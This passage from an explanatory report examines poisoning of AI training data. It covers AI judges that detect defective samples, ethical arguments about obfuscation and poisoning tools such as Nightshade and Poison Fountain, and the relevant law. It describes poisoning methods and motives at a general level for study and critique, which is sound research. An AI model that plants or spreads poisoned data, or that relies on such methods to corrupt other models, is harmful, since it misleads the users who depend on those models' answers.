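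The figures for Kimi-K2 imply that it caught about 79 per cent of the defective samples and wrongly flagged about 18 per cent of the sound ones. At those rates, in a collection where one document in 1,000 was defective, it would flag about 230 sound documents for each defective one it caught.

None of the six models was among the strongest available by late 2026, and each worked from a single prompt. A stronger model that could run the code would probably do much better. AI judges already do well on some tasks. Gyevnár and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the outcomes of their runs, and its agreement with a human checker, measured by kappa, was 0.80 in the first experiment and 0.76 in the second.

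Developers need to test an AI judge on the task it will do, which still takes some human labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that researchers who let models label their data would reach wrong statistical conclusions in 31 to 50 per cent of cases. As few as 100 human labels prevented false discoveries better than elaborate corrections to the models' labels.

Several AI judges can be better than one if they make different mistakes. In the experiment with altered datasets, the three agents rarely flagged the same runs. When the researchers counted a dataset as suspect if any of the three flagged it, detection with the scientist persona rose by 41 percentage points. Combining judges also combines their false alarms, and it helps much less if they all learned the same falsehood from the same pages.

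### Checks that don't rest on the web

The colleague who looked up `datetime.UTC` could have checked it in seconds by running one line in Python 3.11. Running a program also exposes some errors in logic. For example, the Poison Fountain sample that records an empty value when it has data would fail a test that saves something and reads it back. But if an AI agent writes both the program and its tests from the same false page, the program can pass every test.

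Repeating a scientific analysis on the same file would only reproduce the error. A scientist who doubted the Philadelphia figures could ask the police for their records or count stops from another source. New evidence is slow and expensive to collect, and for some questions nobody else has any. Survey researchers can more cheaply question a small group in person and see whether the online answers differ. But a difference could mean that the online respondents are a different sort of people, not that they are machines.

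A cryptographic signature on a dataset would expose an altered copy passed off as the original, but not one presented as an honest update by somebody else, because a fraudster can sign false data too. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could certify that a dataset is real, particularly in fields where data are easy to invent but hard to collect. The certifier would have to look at how the data were collected, since other files online could also be false.

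## Whether flooding is justified

Adding noise to a shared record makes work for other people and may mislead some of them. Brunton and Nissenbaum argue in *Obfuscation* (2015) that it can still be permissible. They wrote about searches, adverts and shop records, but people who poison AI training data now defend themselves on similar grounds.

### The argument for obfuscation

Brunton and Nissenbaum's case has four steps:

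1. The companies and governments that collect data have much more power and knowledge than the people they collect it from.
2. Most people have no realistic way to refuse.
3. Noise is a modest form of resistance that people without money, expertise or influence can use.
4. Such people may therefore use it, as long as their aim is legitimate, the harm is in proportion to the aim and no gentler method would work as well.

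A lender can reject an applicant because of a profile the applicant has never seen. Collecting data can also shift risk onto the people it describes. A credit bureau's files protect lenders from bad debts but expose customers to identity theft if a subcontractor is careless. Brunton and Nissenbaum also draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever somebody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power goes unused. On this view, a detailed profile is objectionable before anyone uses it.

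Brunton and Nissenbaum argue for the second step in *The Fantasy of Opting Out* by describing an ordinary city-dweller who is on camera from the moment she leaves her flat. She could avoid most data collection only by giving up her phone, her bank cards and many kinds of job. Howe and Nissenbaum, however, accept that people can switch to a search engine that doesn't track them, but see no similar way to escape advertising networks short of leaving the web. The second step therefore supports AdNauseam better than TrackMeNot.

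AdNauseam does less well on the last condition in the fourth step, because uBlock Origin, the blocker it builds on, protects its user slightly better without clicking on anything. The fake clicks therefore need another justification, either as a protest or because they damage the tracking business, and nobody has shown that they do such damage.

The third step relies on the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied how Malaysian peasants resisted more powerful people by working slowly, feigning ignorance and pilfering. He called these methods "weapons of the weak". Neil Chilson (2018), reviewing the book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, doubts that noise favours the weak, because most people already have some privacy simply because nobody is interested in them, whereas a celebrity has much more to fear from a camera in a lift. The book's own examples also include pro-government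 Twitter bots, a car-sharing company that placed fake orders with its rivals, and a government agency that slowed a court case by producing far too many documents.

Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that powerful people seldom need obfuscation, since they have lawyers, official secrecy and force. That reply looks weaker now, because the Chinese government has all three and still posted hundreds of millions of distracting messages. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn that armed forces' growing reliance on AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy.

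The futurist David Brin argues that elites will always obfuscate better than ordinary people, who will only have helped to spoil a shared resource. Selinger answers that volunteers can write free tools for everyone. Free tools remove the price of the software but not the differences in scale. A student and a billionaire can get the same decoys from a free browser extension, but the billionaire can also pay for 10,000 web pages. Even if people with little power can use noise, they may not be better off once everyone uses it.

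For the fourth step, Brunton and Nissenbaum turn to John Rawls's theory of justice. Obfuscation must not violate other people's basic rights without a very strong reason. Where the two sides merely have conflicting interests, a just society should prefer the policy under which the worst-off do best, and Brunton and Nissenbaum count people under surveillance among the worst-off. Chilson calls this analysis skeletal, because Rawls's theory is compatible with many systems of property. Chilson accepts that obfuscation is well justified against unwarranted government surveillance, but finds the justification much weaker against companies whose services people value.

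### Dishonesty, free riding, waste and pollution

TrackMeNot sends searches that nobody means, and after a lecture on it, a member of the audience said she was deeply troubled by this deceit. Brunton and Nissenbaum accept that obfuscation misleads people. Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for a victim, but most people would allow a lie that prevents serious harm. Brunton and Nissenbaum therefore argue that a decoy needs a good purpose to be justified, but that a good purpose is not enough.

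Chilson would have liked a distinction between false signals and genuine but misleading ones, such as purchases recorded on a swapped loyalty card. Who receives the falsehood seems more important. A TrackMeNot user sends fake searches to a company that wants to profile that user, and hardly anyone else relies on them. Someone who publishes a false web page may deceive anyone who finds it.

Free riding means using a service while leaving other people to pay for it. Brunton and Nissenbaum see no wrong in using a flooding tool if it is freely available to all and people who don't use it are no worse off. Chilson objects that the real question is what would happen if everyone did the same. Suppose a website earns a penny per visit from tracked adverts and spends 0.7 pence per visit on running costs. If more than 30 per cent of visitors make their data worthless, the site loses money and may close,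 leaving the other visitors without it.

Howe and Nissenbaum reply that a site can sell adverts that match its content without tracking anyone, and that AdNauseam leaves sites alone if they promise not to track. This is a good answer only for sites that could survive on such adverts, and Howe and Nissenbaum give no figures on how many could.

Critics also accuse AdNauseam of click fraud, because advertisers may have to pay for its clicks. Howe and Nissenbaum point out that people commit click fraud for money, and AdNauseam's users make none. That may clear the users of fraud, but a florist who pays for 50 worthless clicks still loses money. The payments go to websites and advertising networks, so until advertisers stop tolerating the losses, the clicks would enrich the businesses that AdNauseam's designers oppose.

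Whether flooding is wasteful depends on whose wishes count. Brunton and Nissenbaum note that nobody accuses a person who searches for "ninja turtle" of wasting Google's servers, and that TrackMeNot uses very little capacity compared with video. Chilson answers that the owner of a resource normally decides which uses are wasteful. Brunton and Nissenbaum think this takes for granted how much control the owner should have, which is the point in dispute. But they agree that anyone who overloads a service needs a very strong justification, such as clear evidence of oppression. Crawler tarpits are easier to justify on these grounds, because the crawler's operator chooses to make every request and can stop at any time.

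The last charge is that obfuscation pollutes data. Brunton and Nissenbaum say this is wrong only if the data deserve protection, and that a company's wish for clean data isn't enough to show that they do. When the public has a real interest in the data, as with a health database, the person adding noise has to justify it. Even then, they would ask how much each contributor has to give up and who benefits. Chilson imagines a whole ethnic group obfuscating its census answers and losing out when the government bases policy on them.

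They also consider it easier to defend people who falsify only their own records than people who affect records about others. Fake searches are mostly defensible on this basis, but false pages in a training set usually aren't, because they can change a model's output for anyone who uses it.

### Poisoning as self-defence

Some artists poison AI training data because they object to companies that copy their work without permission and sell products that compete with them. Other people do it because they fear for jobs, elections or human survival. Zhang and colleagues found that, within a given Reddit community, people who posted about anti-AI actions were less likely than others to post abuse, which suggests that they aren't simply the angriest people in the argument.

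The artists have the strongest claim to self-defence. Thomson, a scholar of visual communication, suggests that poisoning may be more an inventive response than a technical nuisance when companies violate the basic moral rights of artists and users. But self-defence normally justifies only the force the defender needs, and only against the attacker.

Glaze meets both conditions because it affects only people who train a model on the protected picture. Artists don't have to disclose which pictures they have cloaked, any more than householders have to describe their locks. The change is permanent, but this matters little because an artist who later sells a licence can supply a clean copy.

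Nightshade is harder to defend on these grounds. If it works, a child who has done nothing to the artist may ask the model for a dog and get a cat. This harm is small, though, and the child can see the mistake at once. A large effect would take many artists working together, so one artist's share of the blame would be slight.

Poison Fountain doesn't qualify as self-defence, because serving a crawler a false report of a baseball game doesn't make a blogger's own writing any safer. The errors are also hard to spot, so the people they mislead can't easily protect themselves.

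### Poisoning as pressure

Artists could also use poison to bargain. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Data Leverage*, argue that technology companies' dependence on data from the public gives the public power over them. People exercise this "data leverage" when they harm a company's technology, help its competitors, or threaten to do either. The researchers identify three methods, which they call data levers:

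- A data strike, in which people withhold or delete their data.
- Data poisoning, in which they contribute misleading data. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) gives AdNauseam as an example, so the term is broader here than in discussions of model training.
- Conscious data contribution, in which they give data to a competitor they prefer.

A data strike doesn't mislead anyone, but it needs many participants to be effective. Many studies have found that each extra piece of data improves a model less than the one before, so a company with billions of pages loses little when a few thousand are withdrawn. Vincent and colleagues suggest that strikers could focus on one subject, such as a single genre in a film recommender, or recruit the most active contributors. They cite a survey in which half of the respondents were interested in changing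 how they used a company's technology as a protest, and 30 per cent were already doing so. They also cite research on the dating app Grindr, where only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their account or remove their data.

These difficulties help explain the appeal of poisoning, which might let a smaller group do more damage. But a threat works only if the company knows about it, knows what the group wants and expects the damage to stop when it agrees. Secret poisoning can't work as a threat because the company hasn't heard the demand. Nightshade's developers avoided this problem by announcing the tool and its purpose while leaving individual pictures unmarked.

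Damage from flooding is harder to stop than damage from a data strike, because people go back to contributing data when a strike ends, but poisoned pages remain in archives after a deal. Suppose poisoned data costs a company $10 million a year and a licence would cost $8 million a year. If buying the licence ended the damage, the company would save money. But if pages already in circulation went on causing $6 million of damage a year, the licence would prevent only $4 million of it, and the company would do better to refuse.

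*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a paper on queer artists' resistance to AI, mentions fan-fiction writers who took their stories offline and others who wrote sexual stories to spoil the training data. The sexual stories might embarrass a developer, but they don't give anyone false information about the world.

Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), by three researchers at Monash University, defends data poisoning as a form of protest. The article compares it with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat, and with workers who broke farm machinery or put salt in hotel sugar bowls. It also quotes Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". The researchers argue that if companies violate people's rights with the state's approval, breaking the law to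 resist them may be ethical.

Rawls's own definition is narrower, covering only public, non-violent acts that aim to change a law or policy, by people willing to face the legal consequences. Parks acted openly, and the police arrested her. The bus boycott that followed is closer to a data strike, since passengers withheld their fares and didn't damage the buses. The hotel workers are a better match for data poisoners, but their protest affected the guests, who had to drink the coffee.

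A protester could poison data publicly, by listing the false pages and explaining why they were there. Developers could then block every listed page, so the protest would convey its message but do no damage. Privacy tools face a similar conflict. In *Surveillance Countermeasures*, Howe suggests that a tool could be easy to notice while its decoys remained hard to remove, but leaves open whether such a tool exists.

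Wilkowski doubts that poisoning counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the spread of AI slop. This doubt seems too sweeping when applied to Nightshade, which has a public purpose and a demand that companies could meet. It is fairer when applied to groups that plant falsehoods largely to see whether they can. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group called r/poison gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Such groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo.

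### Poisoning to stop AI

Poison Fountain's website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in support of the view that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species", Landymore reports. The project's developers don't want payment or a change in copyright law. A member of the project told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. The member also argued that regulation can't stop AI because the technology has already spread worldwide, and that "What's left is weapons."

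An emergency justifies harming strangers only if the harm has a reasonable chance of helping, and the project makes a weak case that flooding would help. Its fear that AI threatens to kill everyone isn't absurd, since serious researchers share it. If the threat is real, a few thousand wrong answers would be a small harm compared with the deaths that flooding is meant to prevent.

First, nobody has shown that a flood of varied errors damages a large model, and there are good reasons to expect little effect. Second, the argument about regulation also counts against poisoning. If the technology has spread too far for governments to control, publishing false pages won't bring it under control either. Existing models won't get worse, and developers can train new ones on older data.

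Third, a less reliable model isn't necessarily a safer one. A company might release it anyway, and other people would then depend on its faulty code. Somebody worried about losing control of AI should want its behaviour to be predictable and easy to check, and hidden errors make it less predictable and harder to check. Poisoning the data might reduce the danger if it delayed the most capable models by years, but a small loss of quality in all models could add mistakes without delaying them much.

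Poison Fountain also lacks an obvious stopping point. An artist can stop poisoning when companies agree to pay, but a company could satisfy the project's developers only by giving up its main business.

### Harm to strangers

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. The most direct harm is to people who receive wrong answers. If a false page adds one wrong answer in 10,000 to a model's replies about a drug, and two million people ask about it in a year, about 200 of them would get a wrong answer as a result. The developer may see no change in its test results. The Monash researchers acknowledge that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

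A poisoner can fairly say that the company shares the blame, because it sells answers based on text it took without permission and didn't check. This is especially true if the company advertises its model as reliable. Brunton and Nissenbaum use a similar argument about free riding, comparing data collectors to predators who are responsible for what happens to slower prey. But the company's share of the blame doesn't excuse the person who wrote the false dose knowing that someone might follow it.

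Brunton and Nissenbaum's premises also count against this kind of poisoning. They defend obfuscation because people can't realistically refuse to give up their data. The Monash researchers make a similar point about AI, which many office workers now feel they have to use. And if the worst-off matter most, poisoners should consider the people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms because they can't afford a doctor, and who are less able than wealthy users to get a second opinion.

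Poison may also hurt open AI projects more than closed laboratories. Open projects publish their data and filters, so anyone can test a false page against those filters before putting it online. Closed laboratories keep their methods secret and can spend more on filtering and on licences for clean text. Nobody has compared the damage to the two groups, and closed laboratories may collect more false pages because they crawl more of the web. But if poison does hurt open projects more, it will strengthen the large companies that most poisoners want to weaken.

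Noise also burdens the people who check AI outputs. A reviewer who tests a model's answer against the web needs some of the web to be accurate, and volunteer maintainers already receive more reports than they can easily read. Overloaded or misled reviewers are more likely to miss dangerous mistakes, which is a particular problem for anyone who poisons data out of concern about AI safety.

Researchers can expose these weaknesses without putting strangers at risk. Gyevnár and colleagues kept their altered datasets private, even though this made their experiment less realistic, and other researchers have to ask them for a password. The team also says it doesn't advocate this kind of poisoning "under any circumstances".

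### Blocking, licensing and the law

If a gentler method works as well, the argument for noise fails even on Brunton and Nissenbaum's terms. In 2015 they saw little hope in the alternatives because companies profit from the data they would have to give up, new laws come slowly, and advertisers had undermined an attempt to agree a "Do Not Track" standard for browsers. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review of their book in the *Yale Law Journal*, calls privacy through obfuscation second-best at most, behind rules and product designs that make it safe to share data. Brunton and Nissenbaum could accept that ranking and still defend noise until such rules exist.

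Blocking AI crawlers is already common and misleads nobody. It works best when a network company enforces it, because crawlers can ignore robots.txt. But it makes the web less open. Zhang and colleagues cite research on C4, a public training set, which found that more than 28 per cent of its most important and actively maintained sources became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. Academics and small search engines may lose access along with the AI companies.

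By May 2026, more than 340 US local news sites had limited access by the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages for the public. AI companies can get a publisher's text from archived copies, so a publisher who wants to keep them out has a reason to block the archive as well. If the newspaper later closes, its reports on the town council may disappear with it. Blocking creates this risk, and avoiding it is one of the few points in favour of tarpits, since an owner can trap unwanted crawlers while leaving the real pages open to readers and archives.

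Licences pay some of the people whose work AI companies use. In 2024, News Corp signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI that *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, valued at more than $250 million. An illustrator with 200 pictures online has no such bargaining power. Vincent and colleagues mention a proposal for "data unions" that would negotiate for many people at once. Hollywood writers already had a union, and their 2023 strike got the studios to agree not to make them use AI, without damaging anyone's model.

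Regulators can sometimes undo a company's use of data it already has, which neither blocking nor poisoning can do. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photographs and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them. This precedent is encouraging, but it involved one company and its own customers' photographs, and it would be much harder to apply to a model trained on billions of pages.

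It is unclear whether poisoning data is legal. The Monash researchers warn that computer-misuse laws in the US and UK may apply. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting information. It defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data. Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program or the reliability of data.

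Neither statute mentions training data. A site owner could argue that they only answered a crawler's request on their own server, and that the crawler's operator was free to leave. Somebody who uploads poisoned code to another company's platform has a weaker defence and probably breaks the platform's terms. Poison Fountain's published wish to "inflict damage" would help a prosecutor prove intent. Anyone who floods the internet with false claims about a real person also risks being sued for defamation, which is why Pluto, in Stephenson's novel, needed Maeve to promise not to sue.

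Companies whose crawlers ignore a refusal have done fairly well in US courts. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that collecting data from public web pages probably doesn't count as access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although LinkedIn later won a ruling that hiQ had broken its user agreement. In 2025, a New York judge dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed its robots.txt file, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

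Owners can also sue for copyright infringement. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a California judge ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, another judge ruled for Meta on the evidence but thought that training without permission would often be unlawful.

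EU law gives more weight to an owner's refusal. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. It also requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against data poisoning, but doesn't address whether an artist may poison the data collected by a crawler that ignored a reservation.
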